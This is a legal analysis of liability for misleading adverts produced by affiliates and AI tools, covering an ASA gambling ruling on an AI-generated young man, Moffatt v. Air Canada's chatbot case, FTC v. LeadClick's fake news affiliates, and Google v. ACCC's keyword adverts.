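A birth certificate can show that an actor is over 25, but not that he looks over 25. An invented character has no real age, so the marketer needs evidence only about its appearance. This should be simpler, although in a borderline case the marketer can't cite a real age as support.

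The prompt is the obvious place to start, since the ASA remarked on the lack of evidence about Limay's. An affiliate could save its prompt to show that it had asked for a man of 35, but this would only prove what the affiliate wanted. If the AI tool produced a boyish face anyway, the man would still seem to be under 25. A prompt that didn't specify an age would help the ASA more than one that did would help the advertiser, because it would suggest that nobody had thought about the rule.

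The marketer could get better evidence by showing the finished video to people who had not seen the prompt and asking how old the man looked. It would need to look at the spread of answers as well as the average, since an average of 27 could mean that a third of the viewers took him for 22. Viewers would need to see the whole video because the ASA relied partly on the man's excited manner, which would not be obvious in a still image. None of these rulings involved such a test, and the ASA would still form its own view.

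A marketer can also ask CAP's Copy Advice team about a particular advert before publishing it, as CAP's *Gambling consultation guidance annex 2022* (2022) suggests. But this has the same drawback as prior approval by an operator when there are many versions to check.

Leaving a person's age vague is unlikely to help an advertiser. The ASA's *U25s in Alcohol and Gambling Ads Online* describes an alcohol advertiser whose adverts prominently featured UK university students without revealing their exact ages. The ASA referred the advertiser for formal investigation and upheld the case.

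The simplest precaution is to make the character look clearly older. An advertiser that has already hired and filmed an actor may be reluctant to replace him, even if he looks 23. Generating an older-looking character should cost very little, so an advertiser that uses AI has less excuse for showing someone who might look too young.

However, AI removes some of the chances for someone to notice the problem. Casting an actor normally involves an agent, a contract and a day's filming, and any of the people involved could ask how old the actor is. Limay could go from a prompt to a paid post without these steps. It also skipped the sign-off, which may have been the only step where a second person would have looked at the man's face.

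### What changed when an affiliate made the advert

| Midnite advert | Who appeared | Who made or posted it | Rule at issue | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trophy video, May 2025 | Son Heung-Min, real footage | Midnite | Strong appeal | Breach |
| Farewell speech, May 2025 | AI likeness of Alexander-Arnold | Midnite | Strong appeal | Breach |
| Evening at home, January 2026 | Mia Mon, a real influencer | Mon, in a paid partnership | Strong appeal | No breach |
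| World Cup offer, July 2026 | Invented man | Limay Media | Seeming under 25 | Breach |

The outcome for Midnite was much the same in both cases. After the Alexander-Arnold ruling, it had to keep people and characters with strong appeal to children out of its adverts. After the Limay ruling, it had to keep out anyone who seemed to be under 25, including AI-generated characters. The instructions differed because the adverts had broken different rules. Midnite received an instruction over the second advert even though it had not been involved in it, as had the operators in the 2017 fake news rulings.

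This time, the ASA told both the operator and its affiliate, Limay, to follow the age rule in future. The affiliate was held to the same standard as the operator, which remained responsible too.

Neither Mullan nor Evans names the AI tool that produced the man, and Mullan reports no instruction to its maker or to TikTok. The ASA could decide how old the man looked without knowing which tool was used. The toolmaker would also have had trouble applying the age rule. A young man looking excitedly at his phone is unobjectionable in most videos, and the toolmaker may have had no way of knowing that this one would advertise betting, whereas Limay knew it would. Laws that require advertisers to disclose synthetic performers address a separate problem, since labelling the man as AI-generated would not have changed how old he looked.

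In an earlier case about an esports betting advert, Midnite said that a third party had made the advert in breach of its social media policies and that it would not work with that party again. Focus Gaming News' *Dribble Media chastised for esports betting ad* reports that the ASA held Dribble Media ultimately responsible. Ending the contract prevented that third party from making another advert for Midnite, but it didn't check what Limay would publish.

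## Agency law applied to an affiliate and to a chatbot (1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com, 2013, and Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024)

The ASA held Midnite responsible for Limay's advert without deciding whether Limay had permission to publish it. A court hearing a claim for damages usually needs a legal reason to treat one person's act as another's, and agency law often provides one. In 1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com, a US court considered whether an affiliate had acted as an advertiser's agent. In Moffatt v. Air Canada, an airline tried to avoid responsibility for what its chatbot had told a customer.

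### When one person's act counts as another's

An agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under the principal's control. This definition comes from the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), which contains parts of an influential summary of US case law.

Benefiting from someone's actions does not by itself make a person or company their principal. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a company that paid $8,000 to sponsor a website and presumably hoped to gain from it. When a woman sued over a message on the site, the court held that the company was not vicariously liable because it had no right to control what the site published. The ASA's reasoning about the William adverts, which relied on the operators' benefit, would therefore not be enough in an agency case.

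An agent has *actual authority* to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Suppose a shop tells an affiliate to run search adverts for its spring sale. The affiliate has implied authority, a form of actual authority, to choose the wording and search terms, even though the shop mentioned neither. It would not have authority to claim that a rival shop had closed down. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who has to get an urgent document to another city by the next morning and picks the most expensive courier. The assistant probably had authority to do so, because it was a reasonable way to do the job.

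*Apparent authority* depends on what an outsider reasonably believes because of something the principal did. If a casino's website lists an influencer as its "head of VIP offers", and the influencer promises a follower a £100 bonus without permission, the casino may have to pay. But in a case DeMott describes, a seller of scrap railcars dealt with a man using a Recovery Express email address. The man's cheque for about $116,000 bounced, and the seller sued Recovery Express. The court held that the address did not show he could buy railcars for the company, and compared it to a business card with a logo. An affiliate's use of a casino's logo probably would not show that the affiliate could act for the casino either.

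*Ratification* happens when a principal accepts an unauthorised act afterwards, knowing the important facts. For example, an affiliate advertises "free returns" without asking the shop, and the shop reads the advert and tells the affiliate to keep it running. The shop would not normally ratify the advert by taking orders before it knew the advert existed.

Authority matters less when the person is an *employee*. An employer is generally responsible for wrongs its staff commit in the course of their work, even if it forbade them. If a marketing assistant posts a false discount on the shop's account, the shop's rule that staff must check prices is no defence. An *independent contractor*, such as a freelance designer, decides how to do the work, and the shop is not normally responsible for the contractor's wrongs. But a contractor, such as an affiliate, can also be an agent, and the shop may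 then be liable for what it authorised.

### An advert the affiliate had not seen

1-800 Contacts, the leading US seller of replacement contact lenses, discovered in 2005 that Google searches for its name were producing adverts for a competitor, Lens.com. It complained several times, then sued in August 2007. Lens.com blamed its affiliates. More than 10,000 had signed up through an affiliate network, Commission Junction, to promote its brands, and Lens.com had not recruited them itself.

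Judge Hartz (2013) wrote the opinion in *1-800 Contacts, Inc. v. Lens.Com, Inc* for the federal Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit. Two affiliates, Dusty Goggans and Ryan McCoy, had paid Google to show their adverts to people who searched for "1800Contacts". The court thought these adverts unlikely to confuse anyone if their text did not include the competitor's name. McCoy's adverts had appeared more than 448,000 times and attracted at most 3,163 clicks. The court still had to consider the adverts that did use the name, at least one of which McCoy's business had published for a Lens.com website.

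The lower court had decided that the affiliates were not Lens.com's agents, but Hartz doubted its reasons. An agent can be an independent contractor, can work for competing businesses at the same time, as estate agents do, and need not have power to sign contracts for the principal. Lens.com rarely dealt with affiliates directly, but that did not settle the matter, because a principal can allow its agent to appoint subagents. An affiliate can therefore be an advertiser's subagent even if the two deal with each other only through a network.

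The court found that McCoy had no actual authority to publish this advert, so it did not decide whether he was an agent. Actual authority requires the agent to reasonably believe that the principal wants the act done. One of McCoy's employees had written and published the advert without telling him, and McCoy said he would "absolutely" have stopped the practice if he had known sooner. He could not have believed that Lens.com wanted an advert he did not know about, so Lens.com was not vicariously liable for it.

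Under this reasoning, an advertiser could be safer the less its affiliate checked AI-generated adverts. If an affiliate's AI tool put a competitor's name in an advert, the affiliate could give the same answer as McCoy, and the advertiser would avoid vicarious liability because nobody had read the advert. Hartz asked whether McCoy had authority to publish an advert containing the competitor's name. A court could prevent this outcome by asking more broadly whether the advertiser had authorised the affiliate to publish AI-generated adverts unread. An advertiser that knew about the practice and kept paying commission would find it harder to deny having authorised it.

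### Three months to send an email

Lens.com could still be liable for contributory infringement, which does not require an agency relationship. A company commits contributory infringement if it deliberately encourages someone to infringe a trade mark, or if it keeps supplying a product or service to someone it knows, or has reason to know, is infringing.

The court found no evidence that Lens.com had encouraged the use of the name or had known about it before the lawsuit. The earlier complaints had concerned search terms. But the complaint that 1-800 Contacts filed in court on 13 August 2007 included a screenshot of the advert, and Lens.com apparently did not ask Commission Junction to have it removed until 14 November. Lens.com said it had spent those three months trying to identify the affiliate responsible.

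Judge Hartz thought Lens.com might not have needed to know which affiliate was infringing, because Commission Junction could email every affiliate at once and tell them all to stop using the competitor's name. Lens.com cited two earlier cases, one against Google and one against eBay, to argue that it had no duty to act until it knew who was infringing. The court saw a practical difference, because eBay could not have blocked every listing for Tiffany jewellery without also blocking genuine ones, whereas an email to affiliates would have stopped the offending adverts without affecting the others.

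The court decided only that a jury could reasonably find Lens.com liable, and allowed that part of the claim to continue. Techdirt's *Once Again, Buying Competitive Keywords Is Not Trademark Infringement* puts 1-800 Contacts' legal fees at $650,000 or more by 2010, over keyword adverts that had earned Lens.com a profit of $20.

1-800 Contacts v. Lens.com is a trade mark case, so it does not decide who is responsible for a misleading price or an irresponsible gambling advert. Lens.com was not liable for failing to prevent an advert it knew nothing about, but it might have been liable for reacting slowly once it found out. Knowledge and control also mattered when the FTC later pursued an affiliate network. Under the ASA's approach, Lens.com would have been responsible from the day the advert appeared, however quickly it reacted.

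### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to a page stating that they could not apply after travelling. Moffatt bought two tickets, for C$794.98 and C$845.38, and applied within the 90 days. Air Canada refused the reduction, although a representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

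Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot.

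Air Canada's argument would have been just as remarkable if a person had given the answer. A company can communicate only through its staff, representatives or equipment, so if it were liable for none of them, customers could never hold it to what they were told.

Rivers decided the case under the law of negligent misrepresentation, which requires a customer to show that the company owed a duty of care, that it carelessly gave untrue or misleading information, and that the customer reasonably relied on it and lost money as a result. Moffatt proved each of these. Air Canada said the correct rule was on another page, but did not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another.

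The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision actually produce damages of C$670.88, so arithmetical slips seem to have cost Moffatt C$20.)

Negligence requires carelessness, but Rivers did not examine how Air Canada had built or tested the chatbot. The airline had supplied no information about it. A company with records of careful testing might have a better defence to a similar claim, but those records would not be a defence before the ASA, which can find a breach without carelessness.

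Moffatt concerned information given to a customer, not an advert, and the tribunal did not apply an advertising code. It is also a weak precedent. In a message to other lawyers, *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially. Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) treats it as a small step beyond earlier cases on pre-programmed tools, but it may not have been even that, because the tribunal did not say whether the chatbot used generative AI or a fixed script.

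A customer who bought a ticket because of an AI-generated advert might bring the same kind of claim. The customer would have to prove reliance on the advert and a loss, whereas the ASA can uphold a complaint even if nobody lost money.

### Why software is not its user's agent

Rivers treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and did not need agency law. The Restatement leads to a similar result. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes section 1.04, comment e, which describes computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". A program cannot be an agent because it is not a legal person and so cannot hold rights or owe obligations. It also cannot consent to act for anyone.

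DeMott compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Some US laws on electronic contracts use the term "electronic agent", but she points out that the official commentary on one of them describes such an agent as a machine and the tool of the person who uses it.

The rule prevents users from blaming their software. If an AI tool were an agent, its user could argue that it had acted without authority, as the court found McCoy had done with his advert. DeMott rejects this argument even for malfunctions that neither the designer nor the user expected. So if an affiliate's AI tool adds "recommended by doctors" to an advert, the affiliate has made that claim. Whether the advertiser is also responsible depends on its relationship with the affiliate.

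Desai and Riedl mention a chief executive who used AI tools to set up his company's website, generate adverts and deal with customers. When the software quoted wrong prices, he honoured them. If an employee had quoted those prices without permission, honouring them might have been ratification. Because the quotes came from software, they were the company's own from the start and there was nothing to ratify.

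It can be harder to decide whose instrument the software is. Wu discusses a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose AI assistant can shop on Amazon for its users. In March 2026 a US court applied a law against unauthorised computer access and ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit, another federal appeals court, set the order aside in August. It held that the user, rather than Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers with the assistant's help.

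That ruling was about access to computers, not responsibility for statements, and it relied on the assistant running in a browser on the user's own machine. The court left open what would happen if the provider had more control. Many newer systems run on the provider's servers, so Wu suggests asking whose task the software was carrying out. By that test, an affiliate would be responsible for an advert it requested, and the AI tool provider would be responsible for any promotions it had set the software to insert for its own partners.

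Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, argues that current agency law cannot deal with AI developers' influence. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, a "shadow principal" is a developer who designs and markets an AI agent and has a persistent but hidden influence over it. For example, an affiliate chooses the prompt, but the provider has already determined how likely the tool is to produce a fake testimonial. Lee would adapt existing duties, such as an agent's duty of loyalty, to account for this influence.

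### Risky agents without intentions

Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose a different approach in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*. Many laws make liability depend on what somebody knew or intended. Software has no intentions in the human sense, so they worry that a company might escape liability by giving a person's work to a program.

They suggest treating AI programs as agents that create risks, and judging them by objective standards. Courts could presume that a program intends the foreseeable results of what it does, or they could consider whether the people behind it took reasonable care. Any stricter rule for humans would also apply to AI, so that nobody could reduce their duties by replacing a person with a program. Liability would fall on the people and companies that design the program, offer it to others or use it, not on the program itself.

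This would change little for adverts where liability is already strict, but it would matter more under rules that require knowledge. Under such a rule, an advertiser could not defend itself merely by saying that nobody knew its AI tool had made a false claim. The court would ask whether the advertiser had taken reasonable steps to check.

The proposal would also apply to the AI tool provider, which the ASA has so far not pursued. Discussing defamation, Ayres and Balkin compare a language model to a defectively designed product. They would require designers to test their systems, filter harmful output and plan for foreseeable misuse. Users would still have to check what they publish. By analogy, a provider selling an advert generator might be liable if it did nothing to prevent invented customer reviews, and the affiliate that published them might be liable too.

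Desai and Riedl object to describing software as an agent because agency depends on consent, which a program cannot give, and because agency law disciplines agents through lost pay and lawsuits, which cannot deter software. They fear that calling software an agent could lead to legal personhood for it, which could then shield the companies behind it, and they cite Air Canada's argument as an example of the danger. They would rather use agency law to identify problems for engineers to solve with technical limits on what a program can do.

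This objection is stronger against the word "agent" than against the proposal, because Ayres and Balkin place all liability on people and companies, as Desai and Riedl acknowledge. Technical limits would help prevent bad adverts, but somebody would still have to be responsible for the ones that got through.

Kolt (2026) objects to the idea that software is only an instrument, describing AI agents as "not mere tools, but actors" because they can plan and carry out a series of steps towards a goal. An AI system that ran a whole campaign, from choosing the audience to rewriting adverts that produced few sales, would have little in common with DeMott's typewriter. But DeMott's rule does not depend on the user being able to predict what the software will do, so the company that set the system to work would still be responsible.

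In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) take a position between these views. They would sometimes treat an AI system's actions as intentional, depending on a set of factors, without making the system a legal person. Their approach is narrower than the general presumption Ayres and Balkin suggest, but probably harder for an advertiser to apply in advance.

In one of the lawsuits that Ayres and Balkin mention, the radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that he had been accused of embezzlement. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had not believed the answer and OpenAI had warned users that ChatGPT makes mistakes. Neither reason would much help an affiliate that publishes an advert containing a claim an AI tool made up, because the people who see the advert don't see the tool's warning.

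## An affiliate network held liable for deception it could have stopped (FTC v. LeadClick, 2016)

In the Lens.com case, the network could have reached every affiliate with one email, but the court was considering the advertiser's liability. Three years later, in *FTC v. LeadClick Media, LLC*, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit (2016) held that an affiliate network, LeadClick, had broken the federal ban on deceptive practices. LeadClick knew that its affiliates were publishing fake news stories, took part in the deception and could have stopped it. According to the FTC, LeadClick was the first affiliate network operator that an appeals court had held liable for deception by outside marketers.

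### Free trials and an invented reporter

LeanSpa sold weight-loss and "colon cleanse" products online. It offered a free trial for the price of delivery, then charged customers' cards automatically. The FTC alleged that many people paid $79.99 for the trial and the same amount again for monthly deliveries that were hard to cancel.

In September 2010 LeanSpa hired LeadClick to advertise the products through its affiliate network. LeanSpa owed LeadClick $35 to $45 for each person who signed up for a trial through an affiliate's link. LeadClick passed 80% to 90% of this on to the affiliate and kept the rest.

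The affiliates wrote the adverts, many of which looked like news articles. In three typical examples, a reporter called Julie claimed to have tried the acai berry diet products herself and described her progress week by week. The affiliates had made up both the test and the reader comments underneath praising the products. An FTC investigator identified 24 affiliate websites that had each sent at least 1,000 people to LeanSpa through the network, and all 24 were fake news sites.

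### What LeadClick's staff did

LeadClick's staff looked for affiliates that created these sites, although LeadClick did not create them itself. One employee drew up a "scouting report" for the LeanSpa account that listed only fake news sites, with names such as BreakingNewsat6.com. Another told an affiliate that "News Style landers are totally fine" (a lander is the page that opens when somebody clicks an advert). LeadClick's standard contract required affiliates to submit their pages for approval.

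Staff also suggested changes. One advised an affiliate that it would be "much more realistic" to claim a loss of 10 to 12 pounds in four weeks than anything higher. After a state took action against another network, an employee asked an affiliate to check his pages for misleading information. The affiliate was thinking of removing the reporter's picture, but the employee told him to keep it and "just add advertorial". The ASA later ruled against 888 and Casumo despite their use of the same label.

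LeadClick also bought banner space on real news sites and resold it to affiliates at a profit. At times it spent between $1 million and $2 million a month on advertising space, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Connecticut (2015) in *Federal Trade Commission v. LeanSpa, LLC*, the ruling LeadClick appealed. Readers could reach Julie's article by clicking a banner on a real news site, which gave them another reason to believe it.

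There were other warning signs. Three US banks stopped processing LeanSpa's card payments because so many customers disputed the charges. When another bank withdrew, a LeadClick vice president introduced LeanSpa to an offshore processor.

### Knowledge, with participation or control

Under the Second Circuit's test, a company is liable for a deceptive practice that harms consumers if

- it knows that the practice is deceptive, and
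- it either participates directly in the practice or has authority to control it.

Other courts had developed this test to decide when an executive is personally liable for a company's deception. The Eleventh Circuit, another appeals court, had also considered it in a case against a company whose outside telemarketers passed off club memberships as something like health insurance. The Second Circuit saw no obstacle to applying it to an affiliate network. LeadClick had participated through the recruiting, the edits and the banners, and it had authority because it could approve or reject affiliates' pages.

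The test requires knowledge but not an intention to deceive. A LeadClick employee who believed the pills worked would still have known that no reporter had tested them.

LeadClick argued that this was liability for aiding and abetting its affiliates, which the FTC Act does not mention. The court did not decide whether the Act covers aiding and abetting, because it considered LeadClick liable for its own conduct. That conduct included recruiting and paying affiliates that used fake news sites, and improving their pages. The court also held that a company commits a deceptive practice of its own when it knowingly allows a deception it has authority to stop.

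The court relied partly on an earlier case, FTC v. Neovi, about a company that let customers create cheques online. Fraudsters used the service to draw on other people's accounts. The company blamed its customers, but the Ninth Circuit held that the company itself had harmed people by creating and delivering cheques without proper verification.

In *Does the FTC Get a Free Pass From Section 230?*, Goldman, a law professor, calls "allowing" someone else's misconduct a bizarre definition of direct liability. He points out that the cheque company in Neovi at least delivered the cheques, while LeadClick delivered nothing. Neovi also concerned unfair practices, not deceptive ones. Goldman thinks the court applied a kind of "agency-lite", holding LeadClick responsible for its affiliates without finding that they were its agents.

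The objection has some force against the second half of the test, but it does not undermine the result. An employee who makes a false weight-loss claim more believable is participating in the deception in the ordinary sense. A network that knows about the fake stories, never touches them and keeps paying would be a harder case. The court's wording covers that network too, but LeadClick's staff had done much more.

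### Why section 230 did not protect LeadClick

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. For this protection, LeadClick needed to show that it provided or used an "interactive computer service", that the information came from someone else, and that the claim treated LeadClick as the publisher or speaker of that information.

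LeadClick argued that it met the first condition because customers passed through its tracking server on their way to LeanSpa. The court doubted this because customers did not notice the server and gained nothing from it, but it did not decide the point. LeadClick failed the other two conditions because it had helped to develop the deceptive content and the FTC was suing it for its own acts.

An edit removes the protection only if it contributes to what makes the content unlawful. Making Julie's weight loss more plausible contributed to the deception itself, whereas correcting her spelling would not have.

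Goldman complains that the court used the same evidence twice, first to find LeadClick liable and then to deny it immunity. He also defends affiliate programmes as a source of income for online publishers, which the court overlooked when it said the tracking service did not encourage discourse. Using the evidence twice is less troubling where a company helped write the lie. But a network that only failed to intervene in its affiliates' pages would have a better argument that the FTC was punishing it for others' words. The district court accepted that knowing about unlawful content does not make that content the service's own.

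### The $11.9 million and the Supreme Court

LeadClick billed LeanSpa $22 million but received $11.9 million. The district court ordered LeadClick to give up the full $11.9 million, and the Second Circuit upheld the judgment.

LeadClick argued that it owed nothing because it had passed the money on to affiliates. It had to pay them even when LeanSpa didn't pay its bills. Their share of $22 million would have been at least $17.6 million, so LeadClick probably lost more than $5 million on its biggest customer before the FTC sued. The district court refused to deduct the affiliate payments, because a defendant cannot subtract the cost of breaking the law.

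The district court had also ordered LeadClick's parent company, CoreLogic, to hand over $4.1 million of the $11.9 million, the amount LeadClick had transferred to it in August 2011. The Second Circuit reversed that order. CoreLogic had been paying LeadClick's bills on the understanding that LeadClick would pay it back, so it had a legitimate claim to the money even without a formal loan agreement. (The Second Circuit put these advances at about $13 million and the district court at about $16 million. The higher figure fits better with the $8.2 million LeadClick repaid and the roughly $8 million it still owed.) The FTC was left with a large judgment against LeadClick, which had stopped operating in 2011.

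The FTC could not obtain the same award under the same provision today. The district court based the award on section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets the FTC seek injunctions. In AMG Capital v. FTC (2021), the Supreme Court held that this section does not let the FTC collect money for consumers, so the FTC would need another legal basis to do that. The ruling did not change the test for liability, so the FTC could still ask a court to order a network like LeadClick to stop.

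One possibility is a specific trade rule. In 2025 the FTC settled with MediaAlpha, a company that collected the details of people looking for health insurance and sold them to telemarketers. The FTC had accused it of breaking the FTC Act, the Telemarketing Sales Rule and the Impersonation Rule, which covers people who pose as a business or a government body. The FTC said the proposed order included a $45 million judgment to pay for refunds. It also noted that LeanSpa's affiliates used the logos of real news organisations, so a similar case today might also involve the Impersonation Rule. Newsroom America reports that in September 2026 the FTC asked for comments on updating this rule to cover advertising systems that may help impersonators.

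Courts can still order substantial payments in some FTC cases. Gordon's *Ninth Circuit Affirms the FTC's Authority to Seek Damages After AMG Capital* describes a decision upholding over $7 million in sanctions against people who ran an illegal multilevel marketing scheme. The consultancy Analysis Group points out that state attorneys general can also often seek repayment under their own laws. Connecticut sued LeadClick alongside the FTC and also won under state law, so a similar partnership might now help consumers more than it did in 2016.

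### Sellers do not need to know

A seller is liable for its own deceptive advert even if it didn't know the claim was false, because the FTC does not have to prove intent or even carelessness. If an AI tool adds a false "clinically proven" claim to a supplement company's advert, the company has broken the law even if it believed the claim. A network, by contrast, is liable under the LeadClick test only if it knew about the deception.

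A seller's liability for its affiliates' claims is strict in a narrower sense. The district court explained that a seller is liable for its agents' misrepresentations even if it tried and failed to prevent them. But the FTC must first show that the people who made the claims had actual or apparent authority to speak for the seller. It failed to show this in its case against Neora, which sold through independent distributors. Neora gave its distributors guidelines, but the court found that the company could not control "whether, how or when" they did business, according to JD Supra. Under the ASA's approach, Neora would probably have been held responsible because it benefited.

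Sellers also face lawsuits from private parties. Vorys' *Is your Affiliate Network Making your Marketing Riskier?* (2026) describes a Florida case where a federal court found that posts by influencers and affiliates may support false advertising claims against a brand that has rewarded them. The supplement brand Rosabella is accused in another lawsuit of running a misinformation campaign through its influencers, according to 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory*. Some videos promoting Rosabella appeared on an account where nearly everything was AI-generated, including a man in a lab coat giving diet advice.

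The difference between sellers and networks matters most once somebody has found a bad advert. Affiliates of Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online, ran adverts with doctors who appeared to be AI-generated. Medvi's founder said the company works to take such adverts down when it finds them, according to Drug Discovery and Development (2026). If the affiliates were Medvi's agents and the adverts were deceptive, removing them would limit the harm but not undo the breach. A network that removed the adverts as soon as it learned of them would have a good defence under the LeadClick test.

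### A network with thousands of AI-written pages

Suppose a network has 300 affiliates that use AI tools to publish 3,000 product reviews a day. Some of the reviews quote customers who do not exist. The network tracks the sales and pays commission. Its contract lets it reject any page, but its staff rarely check the pages. The LeadClick rulings give some idea of how a court would judge the network's liability.

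| | Probably enough | Probably not enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A spot check that found invented customers | Knowing that AI tools sometimes make things up |
| Direct participation | Giving affiliates a prompt for a fake reporter's review | Providing tracking links |
| Authority to control | A right to reject pages or expel affiliates | General advice on how to write a review |

The network would not need to have read every false page to be liable. The Second Circuit relied on LeadClick's knowledge that fake news sites were common in the industry and that some of its own affiliates used them to sell LeanSpa's products. The court did not ask which pages LeadClick's staff had seen. If the network checked 100 reviews and found invented customers in 30, it would know about the practice and could hardly claim ignorance about the 2,900 it had not checked.

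The outcome would be less clear if the network had checked none. In cases about executives, the FTC can prove knowledge by showing that the executive was recklessly indifferent to the truth, or strongly suspected fraud and deliberately avoided finding out. Frankfurt Kurnit describes a court applying this standard to the owner of a company whose affiliate had used deceptive adverts on Craigslist. The Second Circuit took its test from the same line of cases, so a network that switched off its fake-review detector after the first alarming results would probably be treated as having known too. A network that had never bought a detector would have a better defence. A test based on knowledge therefore gives networks some reason not to check, which is its main weakness.

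Complaints and warnings from outsiders can make it harder for a network to claim ignorance. In October 2026, FTC staff sent warning letters to 25 companies that market health plans or find customers for them, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Warns 25 Healthcare Plan Marketers and Lead Generators Over Deceptive Advertising* (2026). The letters cited earlier enforcement cases. Such a letter would not prove that a network knew about a particular affiliate's page, but it would be useful evidence if the network made no checks afterwards. In the MediaAlpha case, the FTC made a more specific allegation, that the company knew its telemarketing partners rarely sold the cover it advertised. The case settled, so no court had to decide whether this was true.

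A January 2026 ruling on a fuel-card company and its chief executive shows how specific the evidence may need to be. The Eleventh Circuit mostly upheld the FTC's victory, according to Mealey's *11th Circuit Affirms Judgment For FTC In Hyperlink Dispute* (2026). Mondaq's *FTC Wins Eleventh Circuit Ruling Over Hidden Fees and Deceptive Marketing* says the court found that the executive had known about or been involved in the conduct behind four of the five counts, based on evidence that included internal messages and customer complaint data. The court reversed the finding against the executive on the fifth count because there was too little evidence. By the same reasoning, a network that knew its affiliates' reviews featured invented customers would not necessarily know that some of the prices were also false.

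The network's unused right to reject pages would still count as authority. LeadClick told the district court that, in practice, affiliates had to submit their websites only when it asked. The court replied that LeadClick did not deny having the right to review them. LeadClick also began screening fake news pages after the FTC started suing affiliates in April 2011, so it evidently could have screened them earlier.

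Removing the approval clause from the contract would not help a network much. The network would still decide which affiliates to admit and pay, and the district court mentioned LeadClick's power to refuse or remove affiliates that used fake news sites. Neither court asked whether LeadClick's three affiliate managers had time to read everything. A network with 3,000 new pages a day could argue more convincingly that it lacked the time, but it could still suspend an affiliate it had caught inventing customers.

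If the network had no idea that the reviews were false, however, its right to reject them would not make it liable under this test. Its position would be much weaker if it gave affiliates its own AI writing tool with a template for customer testimonials. Once the network knew that affiliates were using the template to invent customers, providing it would look like direct participation. Section 230 would also be harder to rely on, because the network would have helped to produce the words. The FTC has also used a separate theory, means and instrumentalities, against companies that supply others with the means to deceive.

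## Google as maker of the advertising system (Google v. ACCC, 2013, and Google's terms of 2026)

LeadClick was liable partly because its staff had helped to improve the fake news stories. Google also helps to make the adverts it displays, mostly through software. In a case that began in 2007, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, argued that this made Google responsible for misleading search adverts. Google won at trial, lost on appeal and won again in Australia's highest court. At the time, its software only put together words that advertisers had chosen. It now writes some of the words, and Google's terms of July 2026 require advertisers to check them.

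### Adverts under a competitor's name

In *Google Inc v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2013), the High Court of Australia ruled on four adverts, out of eleven that the ACCC had originally complained about. One appeared in a Google search for "Alpha Dog Training" on 12 March 2008. It had that name as its headline but led to the website of Ausdog, a competing dog trainer. Another, headed "Honda .com.au", led to Carsales, a classified advertising site. The other two used the names of a travel company and a magazine to draw people to their competitors.

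The case turned largely on a feature called keyword insertion, which works like this:

1. The advertiser writes the text of its advert and lists keywords, the search terms that should trigger it.
2. It tells Google to use the matching search term as the headline.
3. Somebody searches for one of those terms.
4. Google's software runs an automatic auction to decide which adverts to show. If this one wins a place, the search term appears as its headline.

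A dog trainer that lists a rival's name as a keyword can therefore end up with an advert under that name.

Google's staff sometimes helped advertisers choose keywords. One employee recommended that Carsales use keyword insertion in all its adverts. He sent Carsales a list of keywords to approve, including "Honda .com.au", and added them to its account two days later. When the owner of Alpha Dog Training complained to Google about Ausdog's advert, an employee told him to take it up with Ausdog. Ausdog's agency removed the keywords about four weeks later.

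### How Google lost and then won

Section 52 of Australia's Trade Practices Act banned misleading or deceptive conduct in trade. The ACCC did not have to prove that Google meant to mislead anyone, or that anyone had been misled. By the time the case reached the High Court, nobody disputed that the four adverts were misleading. The court had to decide whether Google, as well as the advertisers, had broken the law.

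The trial judge decided in 2011 that Google had not itself misled users, because they would have understood that it was only passing on the advertisers' messages. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Google Inc* (2012), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia disagreed. They reasoned that a billboard owner only displays an advert, whereas Google's technology produced a response to each search: "Google created the message which it presents." The High Court later quoted this passage. The three judges relied partly on a setting called broad match, which uses Google's algorithms to identify searches related to a keyword. This part of their reasoning was weak, because all four advertisers had chosen exact match, where the advert appears only when somebody searches for the keyword itself.

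All five High Court judges found for Google in February 2013. Three of them, French, Crennan and Kiefel, gave two main reasons in a joint judgment. The first was that, even with keyword insertion, "the advertiser is the author of the sponsored link", because it chose the keywords, the text and the web address. Google's technology "merely assembles information provided by others", much as a newspaper prints its customers' adverts. The judges did not think the evidence proved that Google's staff, rather than the advertisers, had chosen the keywords. The Carsales evidence came fairly close, since a Google employee had proposed the list of keywords, but he had also asked Carsales to approve it.

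The second reason was that ordinary users would not have thought Google was endorsing the adverts, because these appeared under the heading "Sponsored Links" and showed the advertiser's web address.

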